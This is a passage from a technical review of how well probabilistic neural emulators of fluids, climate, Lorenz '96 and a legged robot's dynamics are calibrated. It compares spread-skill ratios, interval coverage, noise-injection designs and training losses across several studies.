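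A one-step test can miss problems that appear over a rollout. On the vortex, flow matching had a coverage error of only 2 percentage points after one step, but its 90% intervals covered 65% of the true values over the rollout. Its rollout error was also 10 to 100 times that of the CRPS network.

Mistakes that all the members share could explain such a decline. Suppose the mean squared error after one step is 1. Random error, which the spread matches, contributes 0.91, and a mistake of 0.3 that every member repeats at every step contributes the other 0.09. The spread-skill ratio is then √0.91, or 0.95. If the flow neither amplifies nor damps errors, after 25 steps the random error contributes 22.75, while the repeated mistake has grown to 7.5 and contributes its square, 56.25. The ratio falls to √(22.75/79), or 0.54. A shared mistake that barely affects the ratio after one step can therefore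 account for most of the error in a long rollout. Greenbury and colleagues did not separate shared from random errors, so this remains a possible explanation.

### Repeating the training

Because a single training run can give unusually good results by chance, Greenbury and colleagues retrained every network in the main comparison from a new random seed, and again on newly simulated training data, keeping the same test simulations. With the new seed, the smoke ratios changed only from 1.16 to 1.18 for the CRPS and from 0.65 to 0.63 for flow matching. With the new data, the coverage errors on the smoke were 11 and 29 points, compared with 12 and 28 originally.

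Accuracy varied more between seeds than calibration did. On the superfluid, flow matching with the new seed was slightly more accurate than the CRPS network, but its coverage error was still 23 points, compared with 4 for the CRPS network. Long rollouts also varied more between runs, particularly for flow matching on the vortex. Two seeds are too few to measure this variation well, but the large differences on the smoke and superfluid are clearly not due to chance in a single run.

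### How much of the fault is compression?

The main comparison changes both the training method and the space in which the network works. To separate their effects, Greenbury and colleagues also trained flow matching on the full grid and the CRPS network on compressed fields. On the full grid, the two methods had broadly comparable coverage. The CRPS network lost little coverage when trained on compressed fields, although its error rose on the smoke and the chemicals. On the superfluid, its ensemble collapsed, so there was no result to compare.

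Much of flow matching's undercoverage therefore comes from working on compressed fields, not from flow matching in general. The previous section suggested that coverage drops because the autoencoder discards detail that no member can restore. This can't be the whole cause, because the compressed CRPS network used the same kind of autoencoder and kept most of its coverage. Lost detail should also matter less as the rollout continues and other errors grow, yet flow matching's coverage kept falling. Flow matching must interact with the compressed fields in some way that these tests don't identify.

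Much stronger compression did less damage in *Lost in Latent Space*, which used diffusion networks. The paper tested a gas with colliding shock waves, a fluid heated from below, and a three-dimensional cloud of interstellar gas. For each system, it trained autoencoders at three compression rates, which ranged from 48-fold to 1,280-fold across the systems, and ran 16 ensemble members from each of 64 test states. The spread-skill ratio was close to 1 and fell slightly as compression increased.

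Higher compression also had little effect on the ensembles' accuracy. For the shock waves in the last 40 of 100 time steps, raising the compression from 80-fold to 1,280-fold increased the autoencoder's own reconstruction error from 2.0% to 14.4% of the field's standard deviation, but the forecast error rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far the spread could fall short because of detail lost in compression. If reconstruction errors are independent of the other forecast errors and absent from the spread, they make up (14.4/40.0)², or 13%, of the squared error at 1,280-fold compression. An otherwise perfect ensemble would then have a spread-to-error ratio of 0.93. In the first 20 steps, the forecast error is only 9.3% and the reconstruction error is 6.0%, so the share rises to 42% and the ratio falls to 0.76. Compression therefore harms calibration most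 when the emulator is otherwise accurate. This may be why even mild compression mattered in the one-step smoke tests, where total errors were below 1%.

*Lost in Latent Space* also compared the forecasts with reconstructed fields instead of the originals, which removes the effect of detail lost in compression. The ratio still fell with compression, but by less. The study suggests overfitting as a cause, because compression leaves the network with less data to learn from, and warns that this could make tests on datasets of 10 to 100 gigabytes misleading. Greenbury and colleagues' 200 smoke simulations occupy only about 3 gigabytes in single precision, and their flow-matching network made many more passes over the data than the CRPS network did. Overfitting could therefore account for part of the unexplained interaction. Their repeat with new training data doesn't test this, because the new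 set was the same size, but training on several times as many simulations would.

### The same loss in different networks

The spread can also change when the loss stays the same. When Greenbury and colleagues replaced the transformer with a Fourier neural operator, a network that works partly on the waves making up each field, the CRPS ensemble's ratio fell from 1.16 to 0.71 on the smoke and from 0.92 to 0.56 on the superfluid, but rose from 1.07 to 1.82 on the vortex. The new network also received its noise differently, as an extra input field, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

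Diaconu and colleagues found similar variation when they converted deterministic emulators into probabilistic ones. They copied the trained weights, added a small branch that injects noise, and continued training on the fair CRPS, usually with four ensemble members. The noise had almost no effect at first, so the network started close to its old behaviour and gradually learned how far apart the members should be. The conversion added between 1% and 25% to the original training time.

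The method was applied to three families of network. Walrus works on the full grid and receives the six most recent states. Lola works on compressed fields and uses the architecture from *Lost in Latent Space*. Poseidon receives only the current state, at reduced resolution. The table gives the corrected spread-skill ratio for 16-member ensembles, averaged over rollouts of 100 or 200 steps. Each value is the median over test simulations.

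| Network | Heated fluid | Shock waves | Shear flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Lola | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| Poseidon | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.98 |

Diaconu and colleagues attribute Poseidon's excess spread to its lack of past states, which leaves more futures possible, and Lola's insufficient spread to compression. Neither explanation fits all the results. Lola compresses both the heated fluid and the shear flow 256-fold, but its ratio is 0.96 for the heated fluid and 0.61 for the shear flow. Poseidon lacks past states on the shear flow too, where its ratio is almost exactly 1. The ratio of 1.62 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 1.96. Each ratio is also an average over a whole rollout, so too much spread early on could offset too little later.

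The conversion reduced the CRPS over the rollout by 20% to 54% compared with using the same computation for more deterministic training. Part of this gain comes from having an ensemble at all, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error. But Diaconu and colleagues also fine-tuned a deterministic network four times to make an ensemble, and concluded that most of the gain came from the loss function. The error of the ensemble mean fell by up to 30%, though for Poseidon on the shear flow it didn't fall at all. On a 640-million-parameter network already trained on several physical systems, the method reduced the CRPS by 34% to 40% for the heated fluid and for a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas.

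### When the ratio and the coverage disagree

The smoke ensemble trained on the CRPS has a ratio of 1.16, which suggests too much spread, but its intervals contain the truth too rarely. The small number of members may be the cause, since even a perfect ten-member ensemble has coverage that is too low if the evaluator interpolates between members in the usual way.

If the errors are normally distributed, the spread is wrong by the same factor everywhere, and the ensemble has ten members, then each ratio implies a particular mean coverage error. For a perfect ensemble, this error is about 8 points. The table compares the implied values with those that Greenbury and colleagues reported.

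| System | Training | Ratio | Implied coverage error | Reported coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | CRPS | 1.07 | 6 | 4 |
| Vortex | Flow matching | 1.31 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoke | CRPS | 1.16 | 4 | 12 |
| Smoke | Flow matching | 0.65 | 21 | 28 |
| Chemicals | CRPS | 0.67 | 20 | 20 |
| Chemicals | Flow matching | 0.57 | 24 | 18 |
| Superfluid | CRPS | 0.92 | 11 | 4 |
| Superfluid | Flow matching | 0.44 | 29 | 24 |

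On the vortex, flow matching has exactly the coverage error expected of an ensemble with 31% too much spread. The excess spread widens the intervals about as much as having too few members narrows them. The CRPS ensemble is probably better calibrated despite its larger coverage error, and a test with 50 or more members would likely reverse their ranking on coverage error.

The superfluid ensembles cover the truth more often than their ratios of spread to error imply. Errors concentrated in a few places could explain this, because the ratio depends on squared errors, while coverage counts every cell equally. Suppose the spread is 1 everywhere, and the typical error is 1 in 99% of cells but 10 in the rest. The ratio is then 0.71, but a large ensemble's 90% intervals still contain the truth 89% of the time. Such a pattern is plausible for the superfluid because about 30% of its grid lies outside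 the trap that holds the fluid, where there is almost nothing to predict.

For the smoke, coverage and the spread-to-error ratio disagree in the opposite direction. If the ratio were 1.16 everywhere, ten members should cover about 82% at the nominal 90% level, compared with about 76% for a perfect ensemble of the same size. Actual coverage at the first frame was 73%. The small number of members therefore accounts for most of the gap between 73% and 90%, but not for why coverage is below that of a perfect ensemble when the ratio is above 1. Concentrated errors and bias can't explain this on their own, because both lower the ratio. The spread would have to be even more concentrated than the error.

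For example, suppose 90% of cells have a typical error of 1 and a spread of 0.6, while the other 10% have an error of 5 and a spread of 6.5. The mean squared error is 3.4 and the mean variance is 4.55, so the ratio of spread to error, after taking square roots, is 1.16. But even with unlimited members, the 90% intervals cover only 71% of the true values. The ensemble has too much spread around the active plumes and too little in the calmer fluid.

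Greenbury and colleagues mapped the smoke ensemble's coverage and found it too low almost everywhere. But the maps average over 20 simulations in which the plumes follow different paths, so they can't show whether the calm parts of each simulation cause the low coverage. Sorting the cells by predicted spread and measuring coverage in each group would test this better.

### A ratio near 1 with poor coverage

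A conventional method can show the same conflict. In *BridgeSRDA*, Ayapilla, Yasuda and Onishi (2026) estimated the current state of a simulated jet stream from forecasts and sparse, noisy measurements. Their reference was an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs 30 physics-based forecasts and adjusts them towards the measurements. They compared it with networks that turn a coarse forecast and the measurements into a detailed state. Version D receives measurements interpolated over the whole grid, while version I receives them only at the sensor locations.

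| Method | Spread-skill ratio | Coverage at nominal 90% | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.99 | 70.7% | 0.0117 |
| BridgeSRDA-D | 0.52 | 62.3% | 0.0125 |
| BridgeSRDA-I | 0.75 | 74.4% | 0.0307 |

The filter's spread-to-error ratio is almost exactly the ideal value of 1, but its intervals miss the true value three times as often as they should. Their coverage is 19 percentage points too low. The number of members explains only about 6 of those points, since a perfect ensemble of 30 members would cover about 84% under the usual interpolation rule. The ratio is an average over 199 successive estimates in each of ten simulations, so periods with too much spread can offset periods with too little. The filter's settings may also have helped bring the ratio close to 1, because they assume a measurement error variance 45 times the true one and artificially inflate the ensemble.

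Coverage is also insufficient on its own. BridgeSRDA-I has the highest coverage but a CRPS about two and a half times that of the other two methods, because its intervals are wider and its estimate is much less accurate. When Ayapilla and colleagues halved the number of network evaluations used to sample BridgeSRDA-D, its coverage rose from 62.3% to 76.5%, but its mean absolute error rose by 18%. Cutting the ensemble from 30 members to ten lowered coverage to 54.6% but raised the error by only about 1%.

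The worst failure came when about three-quarters of the sensors were removed without retraining the network. The filter still performed well, and its coverage rose to 80.5%. BridgeSRDA-D's root-mean-square error increased almost twelvefold, but its spread grew by only 12%, so a user who saw only the ensemble would have had almost no warning. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the truth in 14% of cases.

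## Experiments that vary ensemble size, noise and loss

The developer of an ensemble emulator decides how many members to compare during training, how to feed in the noise and which loss to minimise. With simulated systems, a researcher can change one of these choices while keeping the data and computing budget fixed. Many of the tests below start from the previous section's noise-injected network, which Greenbury and colleagues trained on the almost-fair CRPS with eight members and evaluated with ten.

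### Training ensemble size

Greenbury and colleagues also trained this network with 4 and 16 members on all four systems. Coverage varied a little, but no size was consistently better. Diaconu and colleagues likewise found that smaller training ensembles reduced the performance of their converted emulators very little.

The theory of the loss predicts this. In the earlier example with a normal distribution, the almost-fair CRPS with its usual setting is lowest when the spread is 0.976 of the correct value for four members and 0.994 for 16. That difference would change the coverage of a 90% interval by about 0.6 percentage points. The standard errors of the coverage errors in the main comparison were 0.7 to 1.0 points, so the test could hardly have detected it. The finding doesn't apply to the plain CRPS, where the same change in ensemble size would move the spread that minimizes the loss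 from 0.63 to 0.89 of the correct value.

Larger ensembles also meant fewer examples per training update. Greenbury and colleagues fix the number of predictions per update at 1,024, which allows 256 distinct cases with four members, 128 with eight and 64 with 16. Over a run of fixed length, the 16-member network should therefore have trained on about a quarter as many cases as the four-member one. This loss of variety may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra members. The experiment gives developers the comparison they need to divide a fixed budget, but it doesn't show how 16 members would perform with the number of cases held constant.

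Work on weather emulators provides less evidence about the effect of ensemble size alone. When Bonev and colleagues changed the ensemble size during the training of FourCastNet 3, they also changed the loss and how they drew the noise.

### Evaluation ensemble size

Generating more members from a trained network leaves the ensemble's spread unchanged on average but makes the ensemble mean more accurate. Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, tested this on an emulator of a French climate model, using a rollout of about 80 years under an emissions scenario held out of training. The emulator advances the climate one month at a time, given the concentrations of greenhouse gases, ozone and aerosols. They trained it on the fair energy score with three members, plus a term that compares differences between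 nearby grid cells.

They report that the spread-skill ratio for surface temperature rose from 1.012 with the smallest ensemble to 1.077 with 20 members, and interpret this as a drift towards overdispersion. They give the 1.012 figure for two members in the text but for five in the tables.

| Members | Spread (K) | Error (K) | Published ratio | Ratio with size correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.576 | 2.544 | 1.012 | 1.11 |
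| 10 | 2.550 | 2.432 | 1.048 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 2.576 | 2.405 | 1.071 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2.573 | 2.388 | 1.077 | 1.10 |

The last column recalculates the ratio with the usual factor √((*n* + 1)/*n*). Clyne and colleagues include this factor in their definition, but their published values equal spread divided by error without it. In the recalculated values, the drift disappears, and the emulator has about 10% too much spread at every ensemble size. The five-member ensemble had looked almost perfectly calibrated only because its mean contained more sampling error.

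The fall in error also fits this explanation. With five members, sampling contributes 2.576²/5, or 1.33 K², to a squared error of 6.47 K². With 20 members it would contribute a quarter as much, which predicts an error of 2.34 K, close to the reported 2.39 K. The reported single-member error of 2.525 K doesn't fit, because the 20-member results imply an average of about 3.5 K. The single run may have been unusually good, or the table may contain a mistake.

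### Turning the noise down after training

Users of the same emulator can multiply its random numbers by a constant without retraining it. Clyne and colleagues tried five values of this constant, with five ensemble members each, and concluded that less noise improves accuracy but worsens calibration. Adding the missing correction changes that conclusion too.

| Noise scale | Spread (K) | Error (K) | Published ratio | Ratio with size correction |
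|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.576 | 2.544 | 1.012 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.794 | 1.965 | 0.913 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.399 | 1.967 | 0.711 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.185 | 1.972 | 0.601 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.961 | 1.981 | 0.485 | 0.53 |

Reducing the scale from 1.0 to 0.8 cut the error by 23% and brought the corrected ratio to 1.00, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Reducing it below 0.8 did not lower the error further and left the ensemble with too little spread.

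The best scale may not be 0.8 for another training run. Clyne and colleagues trained the same emulator from three random seeds. For annual land temperature in the final decade, the error varied by 22% between the best and worst seeds, and the spread by 28%. They also used this scenario to choose other settings, so a fair test of the 0.8 scale would need a different scenario.

### Conditional layer normalisation, step by step

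The network of Greenbury and colleagues receives its noise through conditional layer normalisation. For each member, the program draws a vector η of 1,024 independent normal random numbers. The main network has 12 blocks, and in each one a small auxiliary network *A* converts η into three vectors, *a*, *b* and *g*. These have one entry for each channel, meaning each of the 568 numbers with which the main network describes a patch of the grid. If *h* is the signal entering a block and *F* is the block's usual computation, then

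$$[a,b,g]=A(\eta),\qquad \tilde h=(1+a)\odot\mathrm{LN}(h)+b$$

$$h^{+}=\frac{h+g\odot F(\tilde h)}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals at each patch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The vector *a* then scales the signals, *b* shifts them, and *g* sets how much of the block's result to add. The denominator keeps the signals from growing as *g* grows.

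Suppose two channels have normalised values of 1.2 and −0.8. One member might draw a stretch of 0.1 and a shift of 0.02 for the first channel, and a stretch of −0.05 with no shift for the second. The block then uses 1.34 and −0.76. If another member draws the opposite stretches and shifts, its block uses 1.06 and −0.84. Within each member, all patches share the same *a*, *b* and *g*, so the members differ in how they process the whole field rather than in independent noise at each point.

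The small network's last-layer weights start at a hundredth of their normal size, so *g* is close to zero and each block at first adds almost nothing. Diaconu and colleagues can't start with the blocks switched off, because their emulator already works, so they add (1 + α) times each block's result, where α is computed from the noise and starts near zero.

Diaconu and colleagues also use a lower learning rate for the copied weights than for the new noise branch, to preserve what the emulator has already learned. Performance depended little on the exact rates within a suitable range for the architecture, and longer conversion brought diminishing returns. They report these results as overall performance, which is a weaker guide to calibration.

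### How much noise, and where

On the smoke simulation, Greenbury and colleagues cut the noise vector from 1,024 numbers to 256. The error didn't increase, but coverage may have been slightly worse. They also widened the main network from 568 to 704 channels to keep its total size constant, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Diaconu and colleagues got the most consistent results with longer noise vectors and with noise in every layer, especially on complex systems. Shorter vectors, or noise in only half the layers, made the results slightly worse, by an amount that depended on the system. FGN, which uses a noise vector of only 32 numbers for the whole globe, also suggests that a good ensemble doesn't need a long one.

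A simpler option is to add a field of random numbers to the input. Greenbury and colleagues did this with their Fourier neural operator, drawing a separate number for every grid cell. Over the last two-thirds of the rollout, the operator's coverage was worse than the transformer's on all four systems. On the chemicals, its error over that period was 1.3 times the field's standard deviation, compared with 0.095 times for the transformer. This was apparently because spots and stripes kept their shape but drifted to the wrong place.

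This is weak evidence about the effect of input noise itself, because the architecture changed as well. Greenbury and colleagues also tested a U-Net, a network that processes the field at several resolutions, and added noise in much the same way as in the transformer. Its rollout coverage was also worse than the transformer's on the smoke and the chemicals, so architecture alone can produce such differences. A clean test would keep the transformer and add noise to its input.

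### Dropout instead of a noise vector

Greenbury and colleagues also tried dropout as the source of randomness. They applied it at a rate of 10% in every block and kept it on during testing, so each member had different units switched off. Each prediction involves about 8.7 million on-off choices, compared with 1,024 random numbers in the standard version. They trained one dropout network on the almost-fair CRPS and another on squared error. All results are for one step with ten members, and the error is again a percentage of the field's standard deviation.

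| System | Noise source and loss | Spread-skill ratio | Mean coverage error (points) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | Noise vector, CRPS | 1.07 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Vortex | Dropout, CRPS | 2.16 | 15 | 0.028 |
| Vortex | Dropout, squared error | 1.05 | 7 | 0.48 |
| Smoke | Noise vector, CRPS | 1.16 | 12 | 0.56 |
| Smoke | Dropout, CRPS | 1.10 | 9 | 0.62 |
| Smoke | Dropout, squared error | 0.68 | 19 | 1.9 |
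| Chemicals | Noise vector, CRPS | 0.67 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Chemicals | Dropout, CRPS | 1.55 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Chemicals | Dropout, squared error | 0.93 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Superfluid | Noise vector, CRPS | 0.92 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Superfluid | Dropout, CRPS | 0.84 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Superfluid | Dropout, squared error | 0.98 | 4 | 3.6 |

With the CRPS as the loss, neither dropout nor the noise vector was better calibrated on every system. Dropout more than doubled the vortex ensemble's spread-to-error ratio, and on the chemicals it gave too much spread where the noise vector gave too little. Dropout's coverage error on the chemicals was small partly by luck, because the excess spread made up for having only ten members. The noise vector gave lower errors on all four systems.

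A ratio near 1 means that an ensemble's spread matches its own error, however large that error is. The squared-error version is the best of the three by this measure alone, with a ratio within 7% of the target on three systems. Its error, however, is 27 times that of the standard network on the vortex, ten times on the chemicals and more than three times on the smoke. Squared error doesn't reward spread, so the training did not push the ratio towards 1, and the same settings gave a ratio of 0.68 on the smoke.

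These comparisons are not perfectly matched. Greenbury and colleagues took the 10% dropout rate from an earlier weather benchmark without tuning it, and the dropout networks are wider. The squared-error network also had an extra penalty on large weights and saw eight times as many distinct cases per update. That should have helped its accuracy, which makes its large errors more striking.

### Loss variants and when to stop

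Greenbury and colleagues also replaced the almost-fair CRPS with the fully fair version. Rollout errors stayed similar, while coverage improved on the smoke, hardly changed on the vortex and the superfluid, and got worse late in the rollout on the chemicals. In the normal example with eight members, the spreads that minimise the two losses differ by only about 1%. Changing only the random seed moved the smoke's coverage error from 12 points to 10, so ordinary variation between runs could explain most of these differences.

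The choice of when to stop training can matter more. Coverage sometimes worsened while the validation loss was still falling, so Greenbury and colleagues compared keeping the model version with the best Winkler score against keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. Coverage was similar in most cases, but the Winkler rule did better on the superfluid. This precaution adds little computation, because it only requires calculating another score on the validation forecasts.

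Changing the loss can alter how an emulator behaves over time. Clyne and colleagues trained one version of their climate emulator on squared error and another on the energy score, then quadrupled the carbon dioxide in a single step. The climate model being emulated warms for decades after such a change because the ocean absorbs heat slowly. The squared-error version warmed by 3.50 K between the first five years and the last five of an 80-year run, a response similar in shape to the climate model's but smaller. The energy-score version warmed by only 0.98 K between the same periods, so it was already close to its final temperature in the first five years. Clyne and colleagues suspect that training on the energy score led the emulator to match each month's climate to that month's gases and ignore the delay. All its ensemble members would share this error, so the spread wouldn't reveal it.

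They also varied the length of the rollouts used in the later part of training. The spread of annual land temperature was 0.57 K with two steps, 0.39 K with four and 0.56 K with eight, which is not a steady trend. The best length remains uncertain because each setting was run only once and the differences between seeds are large.

### A small chaotic system: Lorenz '96

In a fluid emulator, many sources of error act together. Lorenz '96 is small enough to control them one by one. It consists of a ring of slow variables *X*, which stand for the weather around a circle of latitude, and many fast variables *Y*, which stand for small-scale processes such as clouds:

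$$\frac{dX_k}{dt}=F-X_k+X_{k-1}(X_{k+1}-X_{k-2})-\frac{hc}{b}\sum_{j:\,k(j)=k}Y_j$$

$$\frac{dY_j}{dt}=\frac{hc}{b}X_{k(j)}-cY_j+bc\,Y_{j+1}(Y_{j-1}-Y_{j+2})$$

Here *X*<sub>k(j)</sub> is the slow variable that *Y*<sub>j</sub> belongs to. In the first equation, the product term carries disturbances around the ring, −*X*<sub>k</sub> damps them, and the constant *F* drives the system. The sum is the effect of the fast variables that belong to *X*<sub>k</sub>. Both studies below use eight slow variables with 32 fast ones each, *F* = 20, *h* = 1, *b* = 10 and *c* = 10, and one also uses *c* = 4. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

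The forecast model receives only *X* and replaces the sum with an estimate plus noise. The truth is known exactly, and so is the cause of the remaining uncertainty. But most of the forecast models are simple formulas with random terms, not neural networks that predict the whole next state, so the results indicate what to test in an emulator but can't replace testing it.

### Changing the weight of the spread term

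Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, trained random terms by running 20-member forecasts and scoring them against the truth at every step with the plain CRPS, a proper score. They compared additive noise, whose strength didn't depend on the state, with multiplicative noise, which grew or shrank with the current values of *X*. The form of the noise determined whether the spread was too large or too small. In tests with 50 members, additive noise gave too much spread at all lead times, up to ten days, while multiplicative noise gave too little for roughly the first five to seven days.

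Ephrati and Woodfield then used the multiplicative noise and multiplied the CRPS's spread term by a weight α between 0 and 1. Lower weights reduced the early spread, as expected. In the normal example with 20 members, the spread that minimizes the loss falls from 0.91 of the correct value at α = 1 to 0.36 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 0. The error also rose as the weight fell, which was less predictable because the spread term doesn't measure accuracy. They think that keeping the members apart prevents overfitting. With *c* = 10 and a low weight, the members started close together but later had more spread than at α = 1, probably because the poorly trained model was more sensitive to small differences.

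This ensemble already had too little spread, so the weight α would have had to exceed 1 to help. Ephrati and Woodfield excluded such weights because they can make the score negative. They therefore didn't test the fair CRPS, which removes the known bias of the plain CRPS by setting α = *M*/(*M* − 1) for *M* members, or about 1.05 for 20. The fair CRPS is occasionally negative, but this doesn't prevent training.

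Training on forecasts of eight steps, about five hours of weather, produced a more accurate additive-noise model than training on two steps, and 32 steps brought little further gain. Training became unstable at 128 and 200 steps, because in a chaotic system a tiny change to the model has a large effect on the end of a long forecast. Models with multiplicative noise trained less well even at moderate lengths, and the one trained on eight steps broke down in very long simulations.

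Ephrati and Woodfield also started forecasts from slightly wrong states. The spread stayed about the same, but for the first few days the error grew faster in the multiplicative version than in the others. Its noise depends on the state, so a wrong state also gives the wrong amount of noise.

### Separating starting-state error from noise

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* starts from 300 true states, perturbs each in 20 ways, and runs each perturbed state with 20 different sequences of noise. The perturbations have a standard deviation of 5% of the system's natural variability. For runs *x*<sub>jm</sub> from one true state, with *j* numbering the perturbation and *m* the noise sequence, the variance splits into

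$$\operatorname{Var}_{j,m}(x_{jm})=\operatorname{Var}_j(\bar x_{j})+\operatorname{Var}_m(\bar x_{m})+I$$

The first term on the right is the variance among the averages for each starting state, and the second is the variance among the averages for each noise sequence. The interaction *I* is the remainder. The paper then averages each part over the 300 true states.

The system's natural variability is separate from these parts and limits how large the spread can grow. Once members no longer depend on their shared starting state, they are as far apart as states picked at random from a long run. The full system's ensembles reached this limit after about 15 to 20 days, and small perturbations affected only how fast they reached it. The limit was slightly too low in all the simplified models, which can make the spread too small at long lead times however the ensemble is designed.

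The interaction term *I* soon becomes the largest part of the variance, but the formula makes this happen in any chaotic system. Once all 400 runs are effectively independent, averaging over 20 of them leaves only a twentieth of the variance in each of the first two terms, and *I* accounts for about 90%. The split can therefore identify causes only early in the forecast.

At lead times of about five and ten days, the model with no noise clearly had too little spread, so perturbing the starting state wasn't enough. Sampling the fitted formula's coefficients from their statistical uncertainty wasn't enough either. With so much training data, the coefficients had almost no uncertainty, and the samples produced almost no spread until about day 15. But the formula was wrong from moment to moment, because the same *X* can occur with different *Y*. An ensemble that represents only uncertainty about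 fitted parameters can miss this kind of error completely.

The most useful change was noise that persists from one step to the next:

$$e_t=\rho\,e_{t-1}+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_t$$

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is a new normal random number and ρ sets how much of the old noise remains. The paper tested persistent noise on normalising flows, neural networks that turn random numbers into samples from a learned distribution. The same trained flow had a spread substantially closer to its error when its random numbers persisted than when each step used new ones. The weights didn't change, so this comparison isolates the effect of the noise better than most in this section. A simple cubic formula with persistent noise was about as well calibrated as the best flows at five days and slightly better at ten, though the flows were a little more accurate.

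Persistent noise increases the spread more than independent noise because successive perturbations tend to point in the same direction and add up. If the system neither amplifies nor damps the differences between members, noise with ρ = 0.9 moves them 2.7 times as far apart after ten steps as independent noise of the same size. Even so, all the ensembles became more underdispersed from day 5 to day 10.

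Ephrati and Woodfield tested a similar cubic formula with persistent noise and got poor forecasts, which they attribute to an overestimated correlation. Their equations also appear to make the noise added at each step about 14 times as large as the rule above would for the same residuals. Persistent noise therefore doesn't help unless its strength and duration are right.

Many noise-injected emulators, including FGN, draw new random numbers at every step. If an emulator repeats a mistake from step to step, as in the previous section's rollout example, its error grows faster than independent noise can spread the ensemble members. Persistent noise might correct this, and researchers could test it on a trained emulator by changing only how the program draws η. The benefit may be smaller for the smoke simulation, which has no hidden fast variables.

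### The evidence for each choice

| Choice | Measured effect | Strength of evidence | Confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 or 16 training members | No consistent change in coverage | Moderate: four systems, and theory agrees | More members meant fewer distinct cases; almost-fair loss only |
| 5 to 20 evaluation members | Corrected ratio steady at about 1.10; error 6% lower | Moderate: one emulator, and theory agrees | Published ratios appear to omit the size correction |
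| Noise scale 0.8 instead of 1.0 | Corrected ratio from 1.11 to 1.00; error 23% lower | Weak: one trained network | Scenario also used for development; large differences between seeds |
| 1,024 noise numbers instead of 256 | Possibly slightly better coverage | Weak: one system | Width of the main network changed |
| Noise added to the input | Worse coverage late in rollouts | Weak | Architecture changed too |
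| Dropout instead of a noise vector, with CRPS | Higher error on all four systems; calibration mixed | Moderate for error, weak for calibration | Dropout rate not tuned; wider network |
| Dropout with squared error | Ratio near 1 on three systems; error 1.3 to 27 times as large | Strong for the loss of accuracy | Extra penalty on weights; more cases per update |
| Fair instead of almost-fair CRPS | Coverage better, worse or unchanged, depending on the system | Weak | Differences between training runs |
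| Stopping by Winkler score | Better coverage on the superfluid, similar in most other cases | Moderate | Few systems |
| Lower weight on the spread term | Less early spread and more error | Moderate: two versions of Lorenz '96 | Simple noise model; plain CRPS |
| Persistent noise | Spread closer to error | Moderate: same trained flow, but a toy system | Hidden variables that really do persist |

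## Disagreement between separately trained networks: robots, atoms and unfamiliar inputs

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different starting weights. Its developer averages their predictions and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the original version, in which each network also predicts a distribution and trains on a proper score. Many emulators of physical systems instead predict single values and train on squared error, which leaves disagreement as the only measure of uncertainty. Nothing in their training ties the size of that disagreement to the error, whereas a noise-injected network trains on a loss that rewards the right amount of spread.

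### What disagreement leaves out

For an input whose true answer is *y*, write the prediction of network *m* as

$$x_m=y+b+d_m$$

Here *b* is the mistake that all the networks share, and *d*<sub>m</sub> is the deviation of one network, which averages zero over possible training runs and has variance σ². Spread depends only on the differences between networks. Both *y* and *b* cancel in those differences, so the spread estimates σ and contains no trace of *b*. Averaging *M* networks shrinks the individual deviations but leaves the shared mistake untouched:

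$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar x-y)^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

If five networks share a bias of 3 and have a typical deviation of 1, the squared error of their mean is 9.2. The error is therefore 3.03, while the spread is about 1. The spread-skill ratio, corrected for five members, is 0.36. Training 50 networks would reduce the error only to 3.00, and the spread would still be about 1.

The target of 1 for this ratio assumes that the truth is exchangeable with the ensemble members. That assumption fails here because the networks all come from one training procedure, with the same data and usually the same architecture, and that procedure doesn't generate the truth. Two networks typically differ by √2 (about 1.4), but a network and the truth differ by √10 (about 3.2).

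Disagreement can still show which predictions are worse. Suppose the shared mistake is always three times the typical deviation. Inputs with deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 then have errors of about 1.5, 3.0 and 6.1, so ranking them by spread gives the correct order even though the spread is three times too small. But if the shared mistake is unrelated to the deviations, the ranking is nearly worthless. Researchers have to measure which case is closer to the truth for each emulator.

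### A learned simulator for a walking robot

The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, predicts the next state of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D from its recent states and joint commands. A control policy can learn to walk from the network's predictions instead of a physics simulator. A follow-up, RWM-U, gives the network five output heads and subtracts their disagreement from the policy's reward, to keep the policy away from states unlike those in the network's training data.

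Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested the system in two studies of November 2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* and *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Singh rebuilt the network and began training only once its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. The rebuilt version confirmed the developers' main claim. On all ten held-out episodes, training on the network's own rollouts gave lower errors over 368 steps (7.4 seconds) than one-step training did. One-step training was slightly better at predicting a single step ahead.

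The released data consist of ten 20-second episodes of simulated trotting on flat ground. Each yields two trajectories that don't overlap, which makes 20 independent trajectories in all. Singh divides the mean absolute error by the mean spread, the other way up from the spread-skill ratio. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute error is

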